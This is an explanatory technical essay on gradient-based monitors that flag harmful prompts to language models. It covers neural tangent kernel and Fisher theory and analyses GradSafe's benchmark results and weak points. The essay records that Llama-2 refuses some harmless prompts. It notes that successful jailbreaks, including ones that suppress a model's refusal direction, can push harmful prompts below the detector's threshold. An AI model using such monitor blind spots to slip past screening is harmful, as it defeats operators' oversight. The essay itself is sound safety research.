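# Gradient-based monitors of model inputs and what the neural tangent kernel says about them

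## Parameter gradients, the neural tangent kernel and Fisher information

A gradient-based monitor classifies the inputs to a neural network by how training on each input would change the network's weights. It can be used to flag harmful prompts sent to a language model. The monitor pairs every prompt with the same reply, such as "Sure". Without updating the weights, it computes which way each weight would have to move to make that reply more likely. It then compares the result with the results for prompts whose labels are already known. GradSafe, for example, compares each new prompt with two unsafe ones.

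Two older mathematical concepts describe what such gradients contain, and both are computed from the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its weights. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one input changes the network's output on another. Fisher information measures how strongly the network's predictions change as its weights move in a given direction.

### Activations, gradients and ways of scoring a monitor

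A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

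Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The parameter gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights.

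The obvious alternative to a gradient monitor is an activation probe, which is a simple, usually linear classifier that takes the activations of some layer as its features. A probe needs only a forward pass, so the extra computation for gradients is justified only if a gradient monitor works better than a probe.

Most comparisons of monitors use AUROC or AUPRC. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example (say, a harmful prompt) scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the share of positives. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision (the fraction of flagged inputs that are positive) against recall (the fraction of positives that are flagged) as the threshold varies. Guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of positives, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing on a balanced test set but far better if one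 prompt in a hundred is harmful. Some papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single threshold.

### Splitting the gradient in two

Write z for the list of C logits that the model produces for an input x, and P for the number of weights. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every weight, with C rows and P columns. The loss depends on the weights only through the logits, so the chain rule gives the gradient as a product:

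g(x) = J(x)ᵀ e(x), where e(x) = p(x) − y.

Here p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is a list with a 1 at the token of the fixed reply and 0 everywhere else. Their difference e is the output error. It has this form because the cross-entropy for token r is −z_r plus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and the derivative of that logarithm with respect to each logit is the softmax probability.

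If a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the fixed reply is the third token, the output error is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). If the model had instead given the reply a probability of 0.98 and split the rest evenly, the error would be (0.01, 0.01, −0.02), and the gradient would be tiny unless the Jacobian were very large. For a reply of several tokens, the gradient is the sum of the products of the Jacobian and the output error at each position.

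A parameter gradient therefore combines two kinds of information, the output error and the Jacobian. The output error depends only on what the model predicts, so anyone who can read the output probabilities already has it. The Jacobian depends on how the weights produce the output for this input. An effective gradient monitor could rely on either, so a good test has to distinguish their contributions.

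### From one input to another

Suppose a training step of size η uses the input x. The weights change by −ηJ(x)ᵀe(x). For some other input x′, a small change in the weights changes the logits by J(x′) times that change, which gives

Δz(x′) ≈ −η J(x′)J(x)ᵀ e(x).

The product K(x′, x) = J(x′)J(x)ᵀ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK. "Empirical" means the Jacobians come from a real network at its current weights. For one pair of inputs, the eNTK is a C × C matrix. Its entries are large where training on x would strongly change the outputs for x′.

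This formula is a first-order approximation that holds for any smooth network if the step is small. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, study safety training using Ren and Sutherland's version, which has an extra factor that converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. They look only at the first token of the reply, reasoning that it largely determines whether the model refuses. In this analysis, teaching a model to refuse one prompt makes it more likely to refuse another, to the extent that the kernel links the two.

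Lu and colleagues call computing the full kernel infeasible for a model with 7 billion parameters, because the Jacobian has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every weight. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculates that even for a smaller case with 1,000 inputs, 100 million weights and 100 outputs, the Jacobian alone would fill about 40,000 GB. But standard software can multiply by the Jacobian without storing it, computing Jᵀv or Jv for any vector v in roughly the time of a pass through the network. Lin uses repeated products J(Jᵀv) to find the eigenvectors of the kernel with the largest eigenvalues. The same shortcut makes gradient monitors practical, since computing Jᵀe takes one backward pass.

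### Eigenvectors as scores over a dataset

Stacking the Jacobians of N inputs vertically gives a matrix J, and the kernel over the whole dataset is K = JJᵀ. If we fix one output c, such as the logit of a single token, K is an N × N matrix of similarities between inputs. An eigenvector ψ of K, which satisfies Kψ = λψ, has one entry per input, so it assigns each input a score.

Lin's conjecture is that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues λ follow features that the network has learned, where a feature is a property of the input such as "the next word is a verb". A score over a fixed dataset would be of little use to a monitor, which has to deal with new inputs, but there is a formula that extends it:

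F_ψ(x) = Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ) K(xᵢ, x).

For an input already in the dataset, this returns λψ, the old score times a constant. Expanding the kernel shows that F_ψ is the inner product of the new input's Jacobian row with a fixed vector of P numbers, Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ)J(xᵢ). An eNTK feature is therefore a linear readout of the Jacobian, just as a probe is a linear readout of activations.

Lin also uses a "flattened" kernel that keeps all the outputs and has NC rows and columns. Each of its eigenvectors has C entries per input, which a further step must reduce to one.

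### Why a linear classifier on gradients is a kernel method

*Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers* (Jaakkola and Haussler, 1998) describes kernel methods as classifiers that label a new example using a weighted sum of the training labels. Each label's weight increases with the overall importance of its example and with that example's similarity to the new one, as measured by the kernel.

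Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, turns out to have this form. Let φ(x) be the features of an input, s its label (+1 or −1) and w the classifier's weights, and add the usual penalty on large w. At the best w the derivative of the penalized loss is zero, and solving for w gives a sum over the training examples, w = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ φ(xᵢ), with some coefficient αᵢ for each. The score of a new input is then

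w·φ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x).

The features enter only through their inner products. If φ(x) is the Jacobian row of one output, these inner products are entries of the eNTK. If φ(x) is the loss gradient, which is what most monitors use, they are

g(x)·g(x′) = e(x)ᵀ K(x, x′) e(x′),

the eNTK weighted on both sides by the output errors. Comparing a prompt with a reference gradient, the stored average gradient of a few labelled prompts, is the simplest case, in which every stored prompt gets the same coefficient. Monitors that use the cosine of the angle between gradients also divide by their lengths, which removes the overall size of the error but leaves its pattern across tokens.

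### What the theorem about wide networks covers

The kernel is best known for a result about the whole of training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) studies fully connected networks with a smooth activation function, where the initial weights are independent Gaussians and each layer's input is divided by the square root of its width. As the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, one layer after another, the initial kernel comes to depend only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, not on the random draw. The kernel also stays constant over any fixed stretch of training, as long as the accumulated training signal stays bounded, which it does for squared error. Each activation barely changes during training, but there are so many that their combined change can still fit the data.

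A constant kernel makes training solvable. For squared error, and a kernel matrix that has an inverse, the fully trained network computes

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y₀],

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, y the targets, f₀ the network before training and y₀ its outputs on the training inputs. The first term is kernel regression, a weighted sum of the training targets. The term in brackets is a leftover from the random start, and it vanishes on the training inputs. Along the way, the part of the error that lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt) with training time t. Directions with large eigenvalues come first, and this is the theoretical reason to expect that the top eigenvectors matter. They can also be dull. On 512 handwritten digits and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457,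 0.00108 and 0.00078, and the first eigenvector was almost a constant, giving every digit nearly the same score.

The limit would also simplify gradient monitors. K(x, x′) becomes a single number k(x, x′) times the identity matrix, so the dot product of two loss gradients is k(x, x′) times e(x)·e(x′). With a shared one-token reply, the second factor cannot be negative, because both errors are negative or zero at the reply token and positive or zero at all others. The output errors would then only scale the similarity between two prompts, and the kernel would determine the similarity's sign.

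Trained language models fall outside the proof for several reasons. They have finite width, and even in the small experiments of Jacot and colleagues, the kernel grew visibly within 200 steps at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. They also contain attention layers, which the theorem does not cover, and fine-tuning starts from weights shaped by earlier training. The size of the initial weights matters too. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues describe how two-layer networks with very large initial weights enter the kernel regime, where the eNTK stays nearly constant, while very small initial weights lead to long plateaus in the loss broken by sudden drops, each marking a newly learned feature. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) also lists a very small learning rate as a condition for a nearly constant kernel.

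Lin acknowledges that using eNTK eigenvectors on realistic models extrapolates far beyond the regime where the theory is valid. Outside that regime, the definition of K and the one-step formula still hold at any weights, but the closed-form solution does not, and there is no guarantee that a gradient feature means the same thing before and after further training.

### Fisher information and the Fisher kernel

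Fisher information starts from probabilities instead of logits. Let p(y|x) be the model's probability for output y given input x. The Fisher matrix over a set of inputs is

F = Σₙ E[∇log p(y|xₙ) ∇log p(y|xₙ)ᵀ],

where ∇ takes derivatives with respect to the weights and the average E runs over outputs y drawn from the model itself. If the weights move by a small step δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the old and new predictions is about ½δᵀFδ. Directions with large Fisher information are therefore those in which a small step changes the predictions a lot.

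Jaakkola and Haussler used the Fisher information matrix F to compare examples under a model that assigns a probability to each example as a whole. If g and g′ are the gradients of the log-probability for two examples, the Fisher kernel is gᵀF⁻¹g′. The inverse matrix corrects for the arbitrary units of the parameters, so rewriting a weight as ten times another number changes the gradient but not the kernel. They also noted that the plain inner product g·g′ is a suitable substitute, and used it for protein models with several thousand parameters, where it still clearly beat the protein model alone.

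Their other experiment shows that a classifier trained on gradients can do well even when the probability model contributes almost nothing. The task was to recognize splice sites (boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene) among 9,350 DNA fragments of 25 letters each. They deliberately chose a poor model that gives every letter a probability of 1/4 at every position, so that all fragments are equally likely. A classifier trained on its gradients still beat two better probability models. The gradient of such a model simply records which letter is at each position, so the gain came from training a classifier, with labels, on a re-encoded input.

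A prompt monitor also differs from this scheme in what it differentiates: the probability of a fixed reply given the prompt, not the probability of the prompt. That puts it close to a confusion that Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, set out to clear up. Many machine-learning papers replace the average over the model's own outputs with the observed label and call the result the empirical Fisher:

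F̃ = Σₙ ∇log p(yₙ|xₙ) ∇log p(yₙ|xₙ)ᵀ.

Despite its name, the empirical Fisher F̃ is not a sample estimate of F, because its labels do not come from the model. The two agree if the model can reproduce the true distribution of the data and has seen enough of it, which Kunstner and colleagues think unlikely for large networks. In least-squares regression, F̃ weights each input by its squared error and vanishes as the fit becomes perfect, while F does neither. In one of their regression tests, on the Boston dataset, the two matrices gave training steps in nearly opposite directions. Sampling one output from the model for each input gives an unbiased estimate of F, and this need not take more computation than F̃.

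A matrix built from fixed-reply gradients has the form of F̃, but the monitor's designer chooses the label rather than observing or sampling it. This matrix can differ greatly from the true Fisher information. If a model is almost certain to open its answer with one particular word other than "Sure", its true Fisher information at that position is close to zero, because no likely output gives a large gradient. The gradient for "Sure" is still large, unless the Jacobian happens to cancel it.

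### Two products of the same Jacobian

The NC × NC kernel JJᵀ and the P × P matrix JᵀJ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If JJᵀv = λv with λ not zero, multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀv) = λ(Jᵀv), so Jᵀv is an eigenvector of JᵀJ. The converse follows in the same way, by multiplying by J. Each eNTK feature v over a dataset therefore corresponds to a direction Jᵀv in weight space.

Whether JᵀJ is a Fisher matrix depends on the loss. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, show that it is one, up to a factor 1/N, for squared error, where the model's outputs are the means of Gaussian distributions with variance 1. For softmax outputs each input brings in an extra C × C matrix, and F = Σₙ JₙᵀQₙJₙ with Q = diag(p) − ppᵀ. This Q is the average of eeᵀ when the label comes from the model. The softmax Fisher therefore depends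 on the predictions as well as the Jacobian, and it can change while the kernel stands still: when Karakida and colleagues trained a network of width 2,000, the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ hardly moved, but that of the softmax Fisher changed throughout and approached zero. (They call F the "empirical" Fisher, as statisticians do when only the inputs are samples.)

Their main result is that, for wide networks with random weights, F has a few very large eigenvalues, as many as the network has outputs, and nearly all the rest are close to zero. For squared error, the large eigenvalues correspond to the average gradients of the outputs. If trained language models are similar, the raw gradients of unrelated prompts will share a large common part, and a monitor will have to subtract or shrink it to see what is particular to a prompt. Multiplying the gradients by F⁻¹ shrinks the common part. But F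 has no inverse when the model has more weights than the dataset has input–output pairs (P greater than NC), so people usually add a small constant to its diagonal first.

### What the cases have to settle

The theory leaves three questions to be settled by experiment. One is whether a reference gradient or an eNTK feature computed at one point in training still picks out the same property later, in networks far from infinite width.

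Another question is what information gradients add to activations. Lu and colleagues prove that the kernel between two prompts is bounded by a weighted product of their activations at a middle layer, plus a small remainder, if the later layers are frozen and the gradients are roughly linear in those activations. Under these assumptions, separating two groups of prompts in activation space also weakens the kernel between them, so gradient and activation features are not independent.

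The last question is whether gradient monitors are reliable on harmful prompts, and especially on harmless ones that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". Lu and colleagues compared 25 prompts of this kind with 25 toxic ones and found that the kernel between the two groups was high throughout safety training. Their measure gives only one overall size for each pair of prompts, so a classifier with access to the full gradients might still separate the groups.

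## GradSafe: comparing a prompt's gradient with those of two unsafe prompts

In 2024, an operator who wanted to screen prompts could call a general moderation service, ask a language model for a verdict, or fine-tune a model as a classifier. Llama Guard, for example, is Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and responses. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a detector that needs only four labelled prompts and no fine-tuning. It was meant to block unsafe prompts before a model answers them, and to remove harmful examples from the data that customers upload to fine-tuning services. The detector used the chat version of Llama-2 7B, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests.

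### Choosing slices with four prompts

One unsafe prompt is "Write fake news on China". The other is a jailbreak template (text meant to get around a model's safety training) that calls for an "unhinged" second answer and ends with a request for a pornographic story. The two safe prompts are requests for a cake recipe and a story about pet animals. Each prompt follows a short instruction, "You are a helpful assistant. Help me with the following query", and is paired with the fixed reply "Sure". A backward pass then gives the parameter gradient.

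The gradient of a weight matrix has the same shape as the matrix. Xie and colleagues slice each gradient into its rows and, separately, into its columns. For Llama-2 7B this gives 1,359,872 rows and 1,138,688 columns, or 2,498,560 slices. These counts exactly match those of the attention and feed-forward matrices in the model's 32 layers, which have 42,496 rows and 35,584 columns per layer. The slices therefore leave out the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the one that produces the logits.

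For each slice s, the average over the two unsafe prompts serves as the reference gradient r_s. GradSafe computes the cosine between r_s and the same slice of each prompt's gradient, and then takes the difference between the unsafe and safe averages:

gap_s = ½[cos_s(A) + cos_s(B)] − ½[cos_s(C) + cos_s(D)],

where A and B are the unsafe prompts and C and D the safe ones. In an illustration by Xie and colleagues, one slice has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 for the unsafe prompts and −0.3 and −0.2 for the safe ones, so its gap is 1.1. Another has 0.6 and 0.3 against 0.5 and 0.4, a gap of zero. GradSafe keeps only slices with a gap above 1. That leaves 11.78% of the rows and 3.53% of the columns, or about 160,000 rows and 40,000 columns. Xie and colleagues call these the "safety-critical parameters", though all the selection step itself establishes is that they distinguish these four prompts.

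### Two ways to score a new prompt

The basic version, GradSafe-Zero, pairs a new prompt with "Sure", computes its gradient and averages the cosines over the set M of slices it kept:

S(x) = (1/|M|) Σ_{s∈M} cos(g_s(x), r_s).

It flags the prompt if S(x) is above 0.25.

GradSafe-Adapt is for operators who have labelled prompts from their own setting. It uses the cosines as features in a logistic regression, which gives each slice its own weight instead of weighting them all equally. In the experiment below, the regression fits some 200,000 weights to only about 5,000 training prompts. Every feature still measures similarity to the same two unsafe prompts, so the new labels can only change how much each slice counts.

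### Results on ToxicChat and XSTest

Xie and colleagues used two benchmarks. ToxicChat consists of 10,166 prompts from real users, half of them for testing. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, count 362 toxic prompts among the 5,083 in the test half, so guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.07. XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them by small edits, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process". Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.44 on XSTest.

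| Detector | AUPRC, ToxicChat | AUPRC, XSTest | F1, ToxicChat | F1, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe-Zero | 0.755 | 0.936 | 0.707 | 0.900 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 | 0.238 | 0.473 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | – | – | 0.594 | 0.686 |
| GPT-4, asked for a verdict | – | – | 0.604 | 0.921 |
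| Llama-2 7B chat, asked for a verdict | – | – | 0.373 | 0.672 |

GradSafe-Zero had the highest AUPRC on both benchmarks, but GPT-4 had a higher F1 on XSTest. The precision and recall figures imply that GradSafe caught 190 of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts and wrongly flagged about 32 of the 250 safe ones, while GPT-4 caught 194 and wrongly flagged about 27. Xie and colleagues attribute GPT-4's higher F1 to its being a stronger model, and they could not access its gradients. Llama-2's gradients separated safe from unsafe prompts much better than the model's own verdicts did. Llama-2 labelled 198 of the unsafe prompts as unsafe, but also about 191 of the safe ones.

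GradSafe-Adapt reached an AUPRC of 0.816 using the training half of ToxicChat. With a fifth of that data, it roughly matched a Llama Guard model fine-tuned on all of it. F1 improved much less than AUPRC, from 0.707 to 0.725, because recall rose from 0.667 to 0.872 while precision fell from 0.753 to 0.620.

The choice of unsafe reference prompts matters somewhat. When Xie and colleagues drew pairs at random from a pool of ten, the AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042. The original pair scored 0.936, slightly above that average. Using five prompts gave 0.928, and using all ten gave 0.932. Replacing the safe prompts hardly changed the AUPRC (a standard deviation of 0.002).

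All these results are for single prompts and one model from 2023. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) retested the method with one of GradSafe's authors and found it weaker on real conversations and close to chance on Qwen2.5-7B.

### The score as an average of kernels

The kernel formula for whole gradients also holds for each slice. If J_s(x) is the part of the Jacobian for the weights in slice s, the slice's kernel is K_s(x, x′) = J_s(x)J_s(x′)ᵀ. GradSafe-Zero's similarity measure is therefore an average of normalized kernels, one per slice. Its single stored point is the average of two gradients.

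The ordinary eNTK sums the kernels of all the rows without normalizing them, so rows with large gradients dominate. GradSafe instead weights its slices equally, whatever the size of their gradients. Xie and colleagues also tried a single cosine over the whole gradient, which is closer to the ordinary eNTK, and the AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633. They conclude that the parameters outside the selected slices add noise. But the single cosine removes both the selection of slices and their equal weighting, so either change could account for the drop.

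GradSafe also uses the reference prompts to choose the slices, which is another complication. Suppose the two unsafe gradients have equal length in some slice, and their cosine with each other is c. Each then has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with their average. If the two gradients are unrelated (c = 0), that cosine is 0.71, because each gradient makes up half of the average. A safe prompt whose gradient is unrelated to both would have a cosine of zero with the average, so the slice would have a gap of 0.71 without containing any information about safety. This may partly explain why 56% of all rows and 73% of all columns have gaps above 0.5.

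A threshold of 1 is much more demanding. The unsafe average cannot exceed 1, so a gap above 1 requires the safe prompts to have a negative average cosine with the unsafe reference. The selection therefore favours slices where the cosine is positive for unsafe prompts and negative for safe ones. In those slices, making "Sure" more likely after the cake prompt would move the weights roughly opposite to the direction that makes it more likely after the fake-news prompt. How to interpret this opposition within one layer also depends on the layer's activations. GradCoo, the method in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025), drops the sign.

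New unsafe prompts are not part of the reference, so their cosines do not get the same boost and should be well below those of the two reference prompts. This is consistent with the low detection threshold of 0.25.

### An example with three reply tokens

The cosine also affects how much the score can depend on the output error. Imagine a vocabulary of three reply tokens, "Sure", "I" and "Sorry", where "I" is usually the start of "I cannot". This is realistic for Llama-2 7B chat, which began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*).

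Let the probabilities of the three tokens be (0.01, 0.90, 0.09) after a harmful prompt and (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) after a safe one. With "Sure" as the fixed reply, the output errors are:

harmful: e = (−0.99, 0.90, 0.09), with length 1.34

safe: e = (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10), with length 0.37

The error is 3.6 times as long for the harmful prompt as for the safe one, because the model was much less likely to reply "Sure" to it. But the two errors point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.97. If the kernel were the identity matrix, the dot product with the harmful prompt's gradient would be 1.80 for a prompt identical to the harmful one and 0.49 for the safe one, while the cosines would be 1.00 and 0.97. Cosine scoring therefore discards much of the information about refusal in the error's length.

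A single slice can still amplify a small difference in pattern. Suppose that changing the weights in some slice affects the logits only in the proportions (0, 1, −3), so that the logit for "I" rises by one unit for every three units the logit for "Sorry" falls. The slice's gradient is then proportional to 0.90 − 3 × 0.09 = 0.63 for the harmful prompt and to 0.20 − 3 × 0.10 = −0.10 for the safe one. If the slice's Jacobian is the same for both prompts, the cosine between their gradients in this slice is −1, and the signs differ only because the predicted probabilities differ. GradSafe's selection step is designed to find slices like this one.

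Size can also matter if the loss covers more than one token. In the implementation that Sheta and Masoudi describe, the loss covers "Sure" and the marker that separates the prompt from the reply, so the gradient is a sum over both positions. When the model is likely to reply "Sure", the error at that position is small, so the marker's term makes up a larger share of the sum and can change its direction.

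### Does the score measure harm or refusal?

The example suggests that GradSafe partly measures the model's tendency to refuse rather than the harmfulness of the prompt. Xie and colleagues did not test this inference directly, but several results are consistent with it.

The GradSafe paper argues that gradients from unsafe prompts resemble one another because making "Sure" more likely after such a prompt means undoing safety training. On this account, the method should depend on that training. When the pretrained Llama-2 7B, which has had no safety training, replaced the chat model, the AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574. The pretrained model must have been trained on plenty of text about bombs and fraud, so the drop would probably have been smaller if knowledge of harmful topics were enough. However, chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and answer in a conversational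 format, and it may sharpen the model's internal representation of harm. The comparison cannot separate these effects from the effect of learning to refuse.

During Lu and colleagues' safety training, refusals of toxic prompts and of harmless prompts that sound toxic rose together, while the kernel between the two groups stayed fairly stable. If Llama-2's safety training had a similar effect, GradSafe's improvement would have come more from changes in the output errors than from changes in the kernel. This is only a hint, because Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning was much lighter than Llama-2's, and the direction of a slice's gradient can change while the overall size of the kernel stays the same.

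The results also depended on the fixed reply. The AUPRC on XSTest was 0.936 with "Sure", 0.914 with "I'm Sorry" and 0.687 with "I". Xie and colleagues regard "I" as a neutral reply that fails to engage the safety-critical parameters, but it is also the usual first word of a refusal for Llama-2. In the three-token example, using "I" as the reply shrinks the harmful prompt's error to (0.01, −0.10, 0.09). A second harmful prompt with probabilities (0.09, 0.90, 0.01) would have an error of (0.09, −0.10, 0.01). The cosine between the two errors is 0.65, whereas with "Sure" it would be above 0.99. So when the model already expects the reply, the remaining error is mostly incidental, and the average of two such gradients is a poor reference.

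A model's refusals alone also detect unsafe prompts well. Röttger and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on XSTest without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). It fully refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts and 14% of the safe ones, and partially refused another 15.6% of the safe ones. Counting only full refusals as alarms gives a precision of 0.85, a recall of 0.975 and an F1 of 0.91, close to GradSafe's 0.856, 0.950 and 0.900. GradSafe used a smaller model, and the two methods may have misclassified different prompts. Still, GradSafe's results on XSTest are about what one would expect from a measure of refusal.

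Hu and colleagues built a detector of this type without gradients. They fitted a sparse logistic regression to Llama-2's logits for the first token of the reply and reached an AUPRC of 0.913 on ToxicChat. The logit for "Cannot" alone gave 0.540. The detector worked better with base models that were more resistant to jailbreaks. The first-token logits thus contain enough information for good detection. GradSafe-Adapt scored lower, at 0.816, though the comparison is approximate because Llama Guard scored 0.701 in Hu and colleagues' tests and 0.635 in those of Xie and colleagues. Not all of the information in these logits is about refusal, since the same procedure reached 0.635 with GPT-2, an early model without safety training.

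If the hypothesis is right, GradSafe's score for a harmful prompt should depend on whether the model would answer it. A successful jailbreak makes the model's first-token probabilities look more like those for a safe prompt, so the score should fall for the prompts an operator most needs to detect. Hu and colleagues saw something similar with their own detector. The toxic prompts it missed included inconspicuous jailbreak attempts and very long prompts with little harmful content. Conversely, harmless prompts that the model would refuse should cause false alarms.

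The Jacobian could still prevent some of these errors, because a model may represent harm even when it does not refuse. According to *HARC* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's internal directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers, and some jailbreaks may work by suppressing the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. If GradSafe's slices pick up the harm signal, harmful prompts that the model answers should still score higher than harmless ones.

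The most direct test of whether GradSafe measures refusal would be to compare its results on prompts that Llama-2 refused and prompts that it answered, but Xie and colleagues did not report these separately. Another test is to use a model that has been trained to refuse fewer harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues added a training stage before safety training that pushes toxic and merely toxic-sounding prompts apart in a middle layer. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 71% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark not used in this stage, compared with 34% without the stage. Its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts was 94%, compared with 95%. If GradSafe measures refusal, it should raise fewer false alarms on the model with the extra stage. A drop would not be conclusive, because the stage also weakens the kernel between the two groups of prompts.

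## What the gradient of one linear layer adds to its activations

Simple algebra shows exactly what the gradient of a single linear layer adds to its activations. The result applies to much of a real model because the attention and feed-forward matrices that GradSafe slices into rows and columns are linear layers.

### The gradient as an outer product

Suppose a layer turns an incoming activation h into z = Wh. Let δ be the backpropagated error, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of z. The weight W_ij multiplies h_j and affects only z_i, so the derivative of the loss with respect to it is δ_i h_j. The gradient of the whole matrix is the outer product

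G = δhᵀ.

For a second input with activation h′ and error δ′, the dot product of the two gradients is

Σᵢⱼ δ_i h_j δ′_i h′_j = (h·h′)(δ·δ′).

Two gradients are therefore similar only if both the activations and the errors are similar. *Deep Fishing* (Gordo, Gaidon and Perronnin, 2015) used this identity to compare images without writing out the gradients. One of the matrices it studied in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, has about 16 million weights, but two lists of 4,096 numbers determine its gradient for an image.

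The backpropagated error has two parts of its own. Let B(x) be the table of derivatives of the logits with respect to z, which describes how the layer's output affects the model's output. Then δ = B(x)ᵀe(x), where e is the output error, and the dot product becomes

(h·h′) × e(x)ᵀB(x)B(x′)ᵀe(x′).

So the gradient combines the activation with B and e. Strictly, neither is new information, because anyone who knows the weights, the fixed reply and all the activations at some depth can run the rest of the network and compute both. A sufficiently flexible classifier could therefore match any gradient monitor using activations alone. But gradients can change how much information a *linear* classifier can extract.

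### Row and column cosines

Take h = (1, 2), δ = (0.5, −0.5), h′ = (2, 1) and δ′ = (−0.5, 0.5). The activations have a dot product of 4 and the errors a dot product of −0.5, so the kernel is −2. The two gradients are

G = [0.5, 1; −0.5, −1] and G′ = [−1, −0.5; 1, 0.5],

with a semicolon between rows. The cosine between the first rows is −1/1.25 = −0.8, and so is the cosine between the second rows. The activations themselves have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8.

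This holds for any linear layer at a single token position. Row i of the gradient is δ_i h, a multiple of the activation, so

cos(row i, row i′) = sign(δ_i δ′_i) × cos(h, h′).

The row cosines of the matrix can differ only in sign. Column j is h_j δ, so its cosine is cos(δ, δ′) times the sign of h_j h′_j. In the example, both column cosines are −1.

A detector that averages row cosines over such a matrix thus measures the activation cosine multiplied by the difference between the share of rows where the errors agree in sign and the share where they disagree. With an activation cosine of 0.6 and agreement in 70% of the rows, the average is 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.24. The activation cosine is the same for every row, so using thousands of rows gives the detector more signs but no more information about how similar the activations are.

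This helps to interpret the rows in which GradSafe's safe prompts have negative cosines with the unsafe reference. If the activations of different prompts mostly point in similar directions, a negative row cosine has to come from the error. There is some evidence that activations are similar in this way, at least at the end of the network. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) found that cosines between the final activations for different samples had a mean of 0.61 and a minimum of 0.25 in Pythia-2.8B, and a mean of 0.66 and a minimum of 0.04 in Qwen2.5-3B. If the same is true in earlier layers, GradSafe's selection mostly finds output units whose error changes sign between safe and unsafe prompts. The sign change could come from the model's predictions (e) or from the way the unit affects them (B), so it does not show whether the score measures refusal.

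If the reply is a single token shared by all prompts, even the signs carry no information in the matrix that produces the logits. The backpropagated error at that layer is the output error, which has the same signs for every prompt, so every row cosine equals the activation cosine. The numerical example above must therefore describe an earlier layer or prompts with different replies.

### Why many token positions break the identity

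A language model applies the same weights at every token position, so the gradient is a sum of outer products, G = Σ_t δ_t h_tᵀ. The kernel for two prompts then compares every position in one with every position in the other:

Σ_t Σ_s (h_t·h′_s)(δ_t·δ′_s).

Row i is now Σ_t δ_{t,i} h_t, a sum of the activations weighted by each position's error at output i. These weights can differ between rows, so the rows' cosines no longer have to be equal in size.

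Two example prompts have identical activations, (1, 0) at the first position and (0, 1) at the second. The first prompt has errors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the second has errors (1, 1) at both positions. Summed over positions, their gradients are [1, 1; 1, −1] and [1, 1; 1, 1]. The first rows of these gradients have a cosine of 1, and the second rows have a cosine of 0. If the gradients were compared at each position separately, every row cosine would be 1 or −1.

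How much this matters depends on the layer. If the loss covers a single reply token, the feed-forward matrices in the last block affect the logits only through one position, so their gradient is one outer product and the identity is exact. In lower blocks, attention carries information from earlier tokens to the last one, so many prompt positions have nonzero errors and contribute to the sum. A loss that also covers a marker token adds another position even in the last block.

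GradSafe's reference is another exception because it averages the gradients of two unsafe prompts, A and B. Even at one position, row i of the reference is ½(δ_i^A h^A + δ_i^B h^B). Its cosine with a new prompt's gradient therefore depends on a mixture of two activations, in proportions that vary from row to row.

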